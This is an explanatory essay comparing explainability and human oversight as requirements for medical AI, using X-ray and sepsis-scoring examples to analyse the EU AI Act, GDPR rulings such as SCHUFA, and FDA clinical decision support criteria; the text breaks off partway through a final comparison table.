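# Explainability and human oversight as separate requirements for medical AI

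## What explainability and human oversight each require

Lawmakers, health authorities and ethics bodies commonly require medical artificial intelligence (AI) to be explainable and subject to human oversight. An AI system is explainable if someone can tell people why it produced a particular output. Human oversight means arrangements that let a person monitor the system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

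Two kinds of hospital program illustrate the difference. One reads chest X-rays and marks where it detects signs of a collapsed lung, which happens when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. The other scores each patient on a ward for the risk of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It calculates the score from the pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results in the electronic record, and updates it as new readings arrive. Both programs are clinical decision support, which is software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a patient's care.

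Verification means checking whether an output is correct, with or without knowing how the system reached it. A radiologist who doubts the mark on the X-ray can verify it by looking at that spot for the thin line of the lung's edge, without knowing how the program works. A nurse who doubts the sepsis score can examine the patient and send blood to the laboratory, but the infection that the score predicts may not have begun. She has much less to go on than the radiologist, so a reason for the score would be more useful to her.

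### Kinds of explanation

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow its calculation without a separate explanation method. For example, a hospital could build its sepsis score as a table of points, with two for a fast pulse, three for low blood pressure, and so on, so that anyone with the chart could add up the total.

Programs that read X-rays are usually deep neural networks, which calculate with far too many numerical settings for a person to follow. To explain the output of such a model, a developer has to add a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces after the model has run. This might be a heat map that colours the areas of an X-ray that most affected the result, or, for a complex sepsis model, a list of the readings that raised the patient's score. These explanations are approximations. In *The role of explainability in AI‑supported medical decision‑making*,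 Gerdes (2024) repeats the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's point that if the explaining model matched the original perfectly, the two would be the same model. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it reports what actually determined the output.

The mark on the X-ray shows the radiologist where to look, but it does not explain why the program classified that area as a collapsed lung rather than, for instance, a fold of skin.

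Transparency, by contrast, means disclosing information about a system as a whole, such as its purpose, training data, tested accuracy and limits. The maker of a sepsis program might publish that it trained the model on adults from four hospitals and that the model missed one in three sepsis cases when tested. A hospital needs these facts before it buys the program, but a nurse can't use them to find out why a patient went from low risk to high overnight. Writers in the field use these terms loosely, and Gerdes notes that some treat even explainability and interpretability as the same thing.

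### Approving, monitoring and deciding on use

Oversight covers several jobs, which different people do at different times. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026), a review of 134 studies, sorts these jobs by where the person stands in relation to the system's "loop" of input and action. A human in the loop must approve each output before it takes effect, as when the radiologist confirms or deletes the mark before the report goes out. A human on the loop watches a running system and can step in. For example, a senior nurse might follow the sepsis scores for a whole ward while the program pages the emergency team by itself. A human over the loop controls the system's goals and limits. In a hospital, that could be the committee that decides whether to use the sepsis program, on which wards and at what alarm threshold.

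The committee wants to know how accurate the program was on patients like its own, which is a matter of transparency. It could do most of its work without an explanation of any single score. The nurse at the bedside, who approves one output, needs information about that one patient. Oversight may therefore depend on explanation for the nurse but not for the committee.

Oversight arrangements can also be combined. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) proposes an agent that prepares packages of low-risk, protocol-bound work for a clinician to review. The agent would work under on-the-loop supervision, with deliberate friction at the high-risk steps. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the work by patient, with AI acting alone on a defined subset of cases and supporting clinicians on the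 rest.

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) offers a finer scale, with five levels of clinical autonomy. The right-hand column shows how these levels apply to the sepsis program.

| Level | Name | The sepsis program at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Displays the patient's readings over time |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Shows a risk score and suggests tests |
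| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares an antibiotic order that a doctor must sign |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Orders a blood test by itself when the score passes a set limit |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Runs the treatment and adjusts it as readings change |

Liu and Liu assign a level to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so the same software may be at A1 in one hospital and A3 in another. The important distinction for oversight is between A2 and A3. Up to A2, a person must give informed authorisation for each case before anything happens to the patient, while from A3 on, the system can act without it.

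Officials in Utah drew a similar line in a draft law that they posted on 24 November 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a blog post on the draft, "meaningful review" requires a licensed clinician to judge each output for the patient it concerns before that patient receives it, with the power to alter it or turn it down. The drafters list five things that do not count:

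- spot checks on some of the outputs;
- checking after the output has reached the patient;
- a bare confirmation that the program worked or that someone filled in the paperwork;
- a set-up in which silence from the clinician counts as approval;
- review by a clinician who is short of time or information, or who has more outputs than anyone could judge properly.

By this standard, the senior nurse who watches the ward's scores is not reviewing anything, because the pages go out unless she intervenes. Explanation might be relevant to the fifth item. The film itself may provide enough information for the mark on the X-ray, but it is much less clear what information would be enough for the sepsis score.

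A hospital can also have very little oversight in practice if the staff with authority to overrule a program never use it. Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, and it takes two forms. A radiologist may accept a mark that the program has wrongly placed on a fold of skin, or may miss a small collapsed lung because the program marked nothing. Similarly, a nurse who sees a low score may put off examining a patient who looks ill. Lazaros and colleagues note that badly designed automation can make people complacent, let their skills lapse or overwhelm them with alerts.

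### Four combinations

A system can have both explainability and oversight, only one, or neither. The X-ray program has both if it comes with a heat map and a radiologist confirms each mark before it enters the report.

A system can be explainable without human oversight. Suppose a hospital uses the points table for sepsis to order a blood test automatically whenever the total passes six. Any nurse can redo the sum and see exactly why the test was ordered, but nobody had the chance to stop the order for this patient. This fits Utah's definition of a "directive" system, which carries out a clinical action under an approved written protocol before a provider reviews it.

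Gerdes takes an example of oversight without explainability from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch. An accurate, validated but opaque system ranks the treatment options for a breast cancer patient and recommends removing both breasts. The doctor has oversight because she is free to reject the recommendation, but she doesn't know why the system ranked that operation first, so she cannot discuss the reasons for the ranking with her patient. Gerdes concludes that the patient cannot give informed consent. That conclusion is open to dispute, since the doctor can still explain her own reasons for or against the operation.

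The last combination, neither explainability nor human oversight, is tolerable mainly where little is at stake. Bispebjerg and Frederiksberg University Hospital in Denmark uses a black-box program, whose workings users cannot inspect, to score knee osteoarthritis and triage patients referred by their family doctors for MRI scans. Gerdes accepts the lack of explanation there because the risk is low. If a hospital also used such scores to order the queue without anyone checking individual results, patients would have neither an explanation nor case-by-case oversight, and an error would usually mean a longer wait.

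### Three positions on how they relate

Explainability and human oversight can exist separately, but one may still depend on the other. Just as a smoke alarm is of little use in a building that no one can leave, an explanation of a medical AI's output may be of little use if no one can act on it.

One position is that explainability and human oversight are independent requirements with separate purposes. A patient may want to know why a program rated her as high-risk even if nobody could have changed the rating, and a hospital may want a way to stop a program even if it can explain every output. Supporting this position would require showing that explanations have a use unrelated to correcting outputs and that oversight works just as well without them. People's stated preferences offer a little support. In a Danish survey that Gerdes cites, the public's first priority was that physicians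 remain responsible for treatment, and explainability came second. *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* (Maas, Franssen and colleagues, 2025) analysed two focus groups with 22 clinicians and AI specialists. Explainability was coded as a challenge and came up four times, all in one group. "Human in the loop" was coded as a solution and came up eleven times across both groups, for instance in answer to worries about responsibility. These results show how a few professionals sort their concerns, but they provide very little evidence about whether one requirement can serve its purpose without the other.

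Others hold that explanation matters only because it makes oversight work. Lazaros and colleagues lean this way when they class explainable AI as a supporting layer, which may help people calibrate their trust or audit a system but need not give them meaningful control. Researchers can test this view by giving clinicians the same outputs, some right and some wrong, with and without explanations, and counting how often they reject the wrong ones and keep the right ones. Explanations serve oversight if they improve that sorting, but if they make clinicians agree more with right and wrong outputs alike, they damage it, and on this view there would be no reason to demand them. Explanations should also help more with the sepsis score than with the X-ray, because the radiologist can check the film.

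On the third view, the requirements are substitutes, so enough of one makes up for a lack of the other. A hospital might use the points table without human review because everyone can follow it, or might accept an opaque X-ray program because a radiologist checks every mark. A related argument, which Gerdes calls the validation perspective, is that reliable performance in trials justifies using a black box. But testing is separate from both explainability and oversight, so a trial showing that an opaque program works does not show that human review made up for the missing explanation. To support substitution, a study would have to remove one safeguard, strengthen the other, and show that patients came to no more harm.

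Explainability and human oversight may catch different mistakes. Imagine a sepsis score that rises because a doctor has already ordered tests for infection. A nurse at the bedside could not see that the score only reflected the doctor's suspicion, but a faithful explanation would reveal it. The nurse might notice that a patient with a low score had become confused, which no explanation would reveal if the program had no record of the confusion.

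### How the two came to stand side by side

Official guidance has only recently paired explainability with human oversight. In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) and asked it for ethics guidelines (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The group's December 2018 draft began from four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had proposed for medicine: do good, do no harm, respect autonomy, and be just. The AI4People project had added a fifth principle for AI, "explicability", which the group adopted. Explainability was therefore an addition to medical ethics, while oversight could draw on the older idea of autonomy.

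The group derived ten requirements from these principles and listed them alphabetically to stress their equal importance. Human oversight was one requirement, and transparency, which included explainability, was another. The group also gave explainability and oversight different purposes. It called explicability a precondition for informed consent, and under oversight it wrote that people who use an AI system at work must be free not to follow its recommendation.

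According to the European Commission's *Lignes directrices en matière d’éthique pour une IA digne de confiance*, the group published the final guidelines on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on the draft. The final version shortened the list to seven requirements. Human agency and oversight is the first, and explainability is part of the fourth, transparency. The EU AI Act later included both ideas.

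The World Health Organization announced its guidance in June 2021 as the first global report on AI in health (WHO, 2021). The International Telecommunication Union reissued the text a year later as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (ITU, 2022). The guidance has six principles. Human oversight falls under the protection of autonomy and also under responsibility, as "human warranty", which includes points of human supervision before and after an algorithm goes into use. Explainability belongs to a separate principle, with transparency and intelligibility.

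The WHO's experts set a stricter requirement for human oversight than for explainability. They wrote that humans should remain "in full control" of medical decisions, and that oversight may vary with risk but should always be meaningful. They asked for AI to be explainable only "to the extent possible" and according to the capacity of the person receiving the explanation. On those terms, a clinician's control might make up for a missing explanation, but not the other way around.

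## European Union law on explanation and oversight

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. A medical program can become high-risk by two routes. The first applies if the program is a product, or a safety component of one, under an EU law listed in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The listed laws include the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and its counterpart for laboratory tests, the IVDR. The second route is through Annex III, which lists uses of AI in eight areas, such as policing, employment and essential services.

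Most software for diagnosis or treatment falls under Annex I. In *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke explains that the MDR and IVDR require an outside assessor for all but some of the lowest-risk devices. The program that marks collapsed lungs and the one that scores sepsis risk would both normally need such an assessment. Patients have a right to an explanation only when a program falls under Annex III.

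### What the manufacturer owes the hospital

Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it. For the X-ray program, these would be the manufacturer and the hospital.

Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the manufacturer to make the system's operation transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions covering the system's purpose, tested accuracy, foreseeable risks and oversight measures. Most of this is transparency, since it describes the system as a whole, but two items come closer to explainability. "Where applicable", the instructions must describe any technical capability to provide information relevant to explaining an output, and must include information that helps the hospital interpret it.

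The words "where applicable" weaken the duty considerably. The manufacturer has to describe a heat map if the X-ray program comes with one, but Article 13 does not expressly oblige the manufacturer to add an explanation method to a program that has none.

*Article 14*, from the same European Commission text, requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The manufacturer can build the oversight measures into the program, or identify measures for the hospital to carry out. Either way, the people who do the overseeing must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

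- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

None of this requires a human in the loop. A sepsis program that pages the emergency team automatically could comply if a senior nurse can follow the scores, cancel a page and switch the program off, and if this oversight is enough for the risk.

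Article 14 requires case-by-case approval for one use, remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. They can do this by comparing the faces, without knowing how the program matched them. The article has no equivalent rule for medical outputs, even those that could lead to surgery.

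### What the hospital owes its staff and patients

Under *Article 26* (European Commission), the hospital must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority, and support. It must follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the program, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the program presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the manufacturer and the authorities and suspend the program's use.

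Article 26 otherwise leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff. It sets no limit on how many outputs one radiologist may review in an hour, whereas Utah's draft law would not count a review as meaningful if the reviewer was hurried or overloaded. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the hospital could disagree.

The Act originally required every organisation that uses AI to ensure that its staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, requires only measures to support the development of that literacy and states that no one has to guarantee a particular level. The competence rule in Article 26 therefore now matters more for high-risk systems.

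Under Article 26, the hospital has a direct duty to patients only if the system falls under Annex III. It must then inform them when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The article does not require the hospital to tell a patient that a program read her X-ray if the program is high-risk only through Annex I.

The right to an explanation has the same limit. Under *Article 86* (European Commission), a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that made a decision based on an Annex III system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe that it adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights.

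The deployer has to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This may not require a full explanation of the system's output. Suppose a program puts a patient in a low-priority group in an emergency department and a nurse agrees. The hospital could tell the patient that the program suggested the group based on her pulse, temperature and complaint, and that the nurse examined her and found no sign of immediate danger. This describes the decision fairly well but might reveal very little about how the program weighed her readings.

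| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe | High-risk systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Manufacturer | Hospital | Interpretable output and instructions | Annex I and Annex III |
| Article 14 | Manufacturer | Hospital and its overseers | A system that people can oversee, including the five abilities | Annex I and Annex III |
| Article 26(2) | Hospital | Staff who oversee the system | Training, authority and support | Annex I and Annex III |
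| Article 26(11) | Hospital | Patient | Notice that it uses the system | Annex III only |
| Article 86 | Hospital | Patient | An explanation of the decision | Annex III only |

For most medical devices, the Act protects patients by giving clinicians instructions, warnings and the power to overrule the program. Patients have no right under Article 86 to ask what the program contributed. National law already requires doctors to explain treatment to patients, which is one defence of this arrangement, but a doctor can meet that duty by giving her own reasons. Whether patients are also morally owed the program's reasons is a separate question.

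### Health uses that Annex III does cover

Annex III applies to healthcare mainly through its heading on essential services, which covers systems that evaluate emergency calls, help dispatch ambulances or triage emergency patients. The heading also covers systems that decide who is eligible for public healthcare services and systems that assess risk or set prices for health insurance.

The European Commission's draft examples in *Essential Services* show how fine the boundaries are. A system that evaluates whether a woman is eligible for a screening mammogram is high-risk, but one that only identifies people who need preventive care is not, as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. Annex III covers setting the price of a health insurance policy, but not checking whether a claim is valid under the policy.

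For hospitals, the most important example is a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department "without performing clinical assessment". Osborne Clarke reads the draft as placing a triage tool that is also a medical device under both Annex I and Annex III, although the wording might suggest that a more clinical tool would fall only under device law. On Osborne Clarke's reading, the sepsis program would be only an Annex I device when used on a ward, and a patient could not invoke Article 86. If the manufacturer also intended it to prioritise patients in the emergency department, it would fall under Annex III as well, and a patient who waited too long could demand an explanation.

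Annex III may also apply through its heading on biometrics. Osborne Clarke notes that the draft guidelines count heartbeats, electrocardiograms and a person's gait as possible biometric data, and treat a system as high-risk if it uses gait to sort patients into early or advanced stages of disease. The firm therefore advises makers of tools for Parkinson's disease, dementia and other conditions to check whether their products fall under this heading. If the final guidelines keep this approach, Article 86 could cover many diagnostic programs that are not used for triage.

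These examples are not binding. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement does not affect whether an intended use appears in Annex III, because it does not change the system's purpose. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, and human involvement can help a manufacturer show that an exemption applies. For example, the Commission would exempt a program that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, because the official must review the relevant information before deciding.

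This exemption is unlikely to cover a triage program, because it does not apply to profiling. EU law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, including their health, and a triage program evaluates health when it ranks patients by how sick they appear to be.

### Whether correct interpretation requires an explanation

The oversight requirement is most likely to bring explainability into the law through Article 14(4)(c), which covers interpreting outputs. If a nurse cannot interpret a sepsis score correctly without knowing which readings raised it, a manufacturer that withholds that information has arguably failed to make oversight possible. The duty to explain would apply to Annex I devices, and the explanation would go to the nurse.

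But interpreting an output can be different from explaining it. Suppose the manufacturer states that thirty in every hundred patients with a score of eight developed sepsis within a day. The nurse can now interpret an eight correctly, in one sense, but she still does not know why this patient scored eight. Article 13 supports the distinction, since it lists information relevant to explaining an output separately from information for interpreting it.

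Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example, and only those that are "available", so it is hard to argue that it requires every manufacturer to create one.

In *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, Panigutti and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at the Commission's own research centre, reached a similar conclusion about the Commission's original proposal. In their reading, the proposal neither required explanation techniques nor banned black-box systems. It relied on documentation and human oversight to deal with opacity, partly because explanation techniques still had serious technical limits.

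After the proposal, lawmakers added the two items on explaining and interpreting outputs to Article 13, and they added the right in Article 86. Explanation therefore has a larger place in the Act than in the proposal. However, the items in Article 13 apply only "where applicable" and Article 86 does not cover most devices, so the conclusion that a manufacturer may sell an opaque medical device still seems right.

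Technical standards could eventually settle what correct interpretation requires. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and authorities presume that a manufacturer that follows one complies with the matching part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include the articles on transparency and oversight.

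For now, the text fits best with the view that explanation matters because it makes oversight work. Article 13 ties how much transparency is required to the duties of the manufacturer and the hospital, and Article 14 mentions interpretation tools as one aid to an overseer. This view also implies that the strength of the duty should depend on the task. A regulator would have a better case for requiring a sepsis score to come with the main readings behind it than for requiring a heat map with a mark that the radiologist can check on the film. By contrast, US rules treat a clinician's ability to review the basis for a recommendation as one factor in deciding whether some software is a regulated device.

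### Data protection law and two court rulings

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is a second possible source of explanations for patients. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

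The rules are stricter when the decision uses health data. A hospital then needs suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people access to the data that an organisation holds about them. For automated decisions covered by Article 22, it also gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. A patient can therefore usually ask for a copy of her sepsis score, but she has a clear right to the logic behind it only if the score led to a decision without real human involvement.

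The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted both articles in cases about credit. Its *SCHUFA* ruling of 7 December 2023 concerned an applicant who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and in this case a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court was worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because the applicant would then have to ask the lender for the logic of a score that the lender had not calculated.

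*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, concerned what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data to produce the result. A complex formula would not be sufficient, because an ordinary person could not understand it. Explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company believed the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would weigh the competing interests.

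In medicine, this could mean telling a patient that her sepsis score would have been below the alarm threshold if her blood pressure had been normal. The words "actually applied" also imply that the explanation must be faithful, not merely plausible.

The Court treated the right to information as a means for the person to express a view on the decision and contest it under Article 22. Explanation again supports oversight, but here the person affected by the decision uses it to challenge the output.

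### How a clinician's involvement can remove the patient's claim

Under these rules, better human oversight weakens a patient's right to an explanation. If a hospital lets a program turn patients away on its own, Article 22 applies and a patient can demand to know the program's logic. She loses that claim if a doctor properly reviews each case, because the decision is then no longer based solely on automated processing.

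This problem is more serious for some systems than for others. In emergency triage, the AI Act would largely solve it, because Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" an output and does not require them to be fully automated. Even if a nurse confirms every priority group, the patient can still ask for an explanation. For these systems, EU law treats explanation and oversight as independent requirements, so a hospital that meets one must still meet the other.

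The paradox does arise for a device that is high-risk only through Annex I. Suppose the X-ray program marks a collapsed lung, the radiologist confirms the mark, and a doctor puts a tube into the patient's chest. Article 22 does not apply because the radiologist made the decision, and Article 86 does not apply because the program is not on the Annex III list. The patient can ask her doctors why they treated her, but neither article entitles her to know why the program marked that spot.

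The patient might still have this claim if the clinician's review is only a formality. In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities warned that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If doctors on a ward almost always follow the sepsis program, a patient could also rely on *SCHUFA* to argue that the doctors draw strongly on its score, so the score is the real decision.

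That argument faces two difficulties. First, *SCHUFA* involved separate organisations, and the Court wanted to avoid leaving people unable to get an explanation from either. A hospital that runs its own program and employs the doctor is in a different position, although it may know as little about the program's logic as the lender knew about SCHUFA's. Second, the patient would need evidence that her doctor had deferred to the program, which would be hard for her to get. Frequent agreement between the two would not prove deference, since an accurate program and a careful doctor should agree most of the time.

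In effect, the GDPR allows a human decision-maker to substitute for an explanation of the program. This makes some sense, because the doctor can give reasons, answer questions and take responsibility. A hospital that says she judged the case independently should expect that she can explain her judgement.

A doctor's review may miss errors that an explanation would reveal to the patient. For example, a program might lower a patient's priority because her record wrongly lists a recent negative test. The doctor would have no reason to doubt the record, but the patient would recognise the mistake if told what had affected the result. She could still use her right of access to see the record, but she might not know which entry to question.

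Article 15 requires information about the logic "at least" for decisions under Article 22, so it might also be possible to argue for a right to such information in other cases. The wording is weak support for that right, and neither ruling establishes it, because both concerned decisions that the Court treated as automated.

### When the duties apply and what may change

The AI Act's duties on transparency and oversight do not yet apply to medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, signed on 8 July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. These rules will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. A triage tool that falls under both annexes seems to be subject to the earlier date.

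It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a hospital could respond to a patient's request for an explanation by arguing that it legally has no high-risk systems.

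Older programs may stay outside the rules for much longer. The Act covers a high-risk system that was already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption applies to the type and model, so a hospital could buy a program in 2029 under the old rules if the manufacturer first sold that model in 2027 and has not significantly changed its design. Manufacturers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

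The amendment also allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements for devices where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has to specify these cases by 2 August 2027. It may limit Articles 13 and 14, among others, but not Article 26. The MDR has detailed rules on instructions for use but no article on human oversight, so the Commission should find it easier to justify limiting Article 13 than Article 14.

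A separate proposal, COM(2025) 1023, could change much more. The Commission published this revision of both device laws on 16 December 2025, as Trevino recounts in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. It would relax the classification of certain devices and end fixed five-year recertification. Looser classification could matter for AI because a program that no longer needs an outside assessor would no longer be high-risk through Annex I.

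The proposal would also move both device laws from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B, so lawmakers have to write equivalent requirements into the product law. The 2026 amendment already moved machinery to Section B and obliges the Commission to add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

If medical devices follow, patients would depend on the Commission to reproduce Articles 13 and 14 in device law. The hospital's duty under Article 26 to assign competent overseers would be even less secure, because device law mainly regulates manufacturers. It is also unclear whether a patient could still use Article 86 for a triage tool that is both a medical device and an Annex III system.

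The proposal is not yet law, as Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* records that the member states agreed their position in the Council on 8 December. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that the Council's version would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. Its members have a commercial interest in these checks, but its concern about AI is consistent with the effect of a move to Section B.

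In November 2025, the Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and would clarify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. It would also make it easier to refuse access requests that abuse Article 15. Parliament and the Council must approve these changes, which were not part of the 2026 amendment to the AI Act. The proposed Article 22 would still cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it would not apply when a doctor genuinely reviews the case.

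## United States rules on clinician review

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's AI Act, so its rules on explanation and oversight are scattered. The most important one for clinical decision support is a 2016 change to device law that removed some software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), partly on the condition that a clinician can review the basis for the software's recommendations. Other rules require a clinician to make or check a decision but do not require anyone to explain what the AI did.

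### The four criteria

Congress made the change in the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on 13 December 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance of 29 January, sets out how it interprets the Act. Software is not a device if its developer intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not take in or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment that measures the body.
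2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It enables her to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient.

The first two criteria concern the data that goes into the software. The third excludes programs that advise patients directly, so these remain devices no matter how well their advice is explained.

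The fourth criterion depends on what the developer intends, so a program does not become a device just because doctors accept its advice without reviewing the basis for it. The FDA says that developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design works. A developer that considers its software exempt does not have to submit it to the FDA before selling it, so the developer usually decides for itself whether the software meets the criterion.

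### What counts as the basis

The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, and give the professional five kinds of information:

- **Inputs:** which medical information the software uses, how to obtain it, and how good the data must be.
- **General method:** how the software arrives at recommendations, for example by applying a guideline or a statistical model.
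- **Data:** which studies or patient records the developer relied on, so that the professional can judge whether they resemble her own patients.
- **Validation results:** how well the software performed in clinical studies, and for which groups its performance is unknown or varies widely.
- **Patient-specific information:** what is known and unknown about this patient, including missing or unexpected values.

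The first four are forms of transparency because they are the same for every patient, while the last changes with each recommendation. The developer does not have to publish the program's code or a neural network's numerical settings.

One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatment options for a patient with kidney failure. It names the practice guidelines it uses, shows how the patient's details match the criteria for each option, and points out missing information. A kidney specialist can use this basis to check the match against the guidelines, reach her own conclusion from the same facts, and compare it with the program's output. An account of the model's internal workings would instead let her trace the calculation.

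Another example comes closer to requiring an explanation. A program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its labelling describes its purpose, users, patients and outputs, but the FDA still considers it a device. The doctor cannot tell which information the program takes from the record, or whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate. She also has no help understanding "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

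A list of key variables explains an individual output, and for a neural network the explanation would probably have to be post hoc. The guidance doesn't specify how faithful the list must be to the model, so a plausible but wrong list might appear to meet the criterion while misleading the doctor.

The FDA now expects less detail than it did in its 2022 guidance. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that developers can now summarise their "general approach" at a level that suits the user. The logic or methods are only one example of what the summary could include. The FDA also advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and avoid overloading the reader. This could help a doctor with ten minutes per patient, but it also gives developers more room to leave out information she might have wanted.

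The law firm Covington notes that the FDA repeatedly asks that recommendations rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. The guidance does not address AI directly, and it is unclear how it applies to tools that use new kinds of data or proprietary algorithms. This is a particular problem for a model that relies on a new pattern in patient records, because a doctor may have no guideline to check it against.

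### Why urgent software fails

The FDA's position is that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also expects automation bias to increase when there is no time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions could therefore fail the criterion even if it displays an excellent explanation.

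The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) discussed urgency mainly under the third criterion. The FDA reasoned that software for urgent decisions directs a professional's judgement instead of supporting it. Critics objected that the Act does not mention urgency. On 6 January 2026 the FDA removed most of this language from its discussion of the third criterion and put the emphasis on the fourth. The version of 29 January corrected two pages that still referred to time-critical decisions.

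Covington agrees with Gonzalez and Newberger that the move makes little practical difference, since urgent software is still a device. But the move does change the reasoning. If urgent software fails because nobody has time to use the basis for its recommendation, then that basis has value only when it helps someone review the recommendation. This fits the view that explanation matters because it makes oversight work.

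The FDA has not defined "time-critical", but Gonzalez and Newberger describe a pair of examples that suggest what it means. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it needs FDA review. A developer whose program looks a week or a month ahead has to guess whether it needs review.

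This example also reflects a second change. In 2022 the FDA said that every risk score for a specific disease was a diagnostic output that failed the third criterion. It deleted that statement in 2026, but did not say that such scores now pass.

### Three products under the test

The table shows how the criteria apply to the X-ray program, the sepsis score and a program that recommends an antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history.

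| Criterion | X-ray marker | Sepsis score with an alert | Antibiotic recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Fails | Depends on how often it takes readings | Passes |
| 2. Medical information | Fails | Depends on the same point | Passes |
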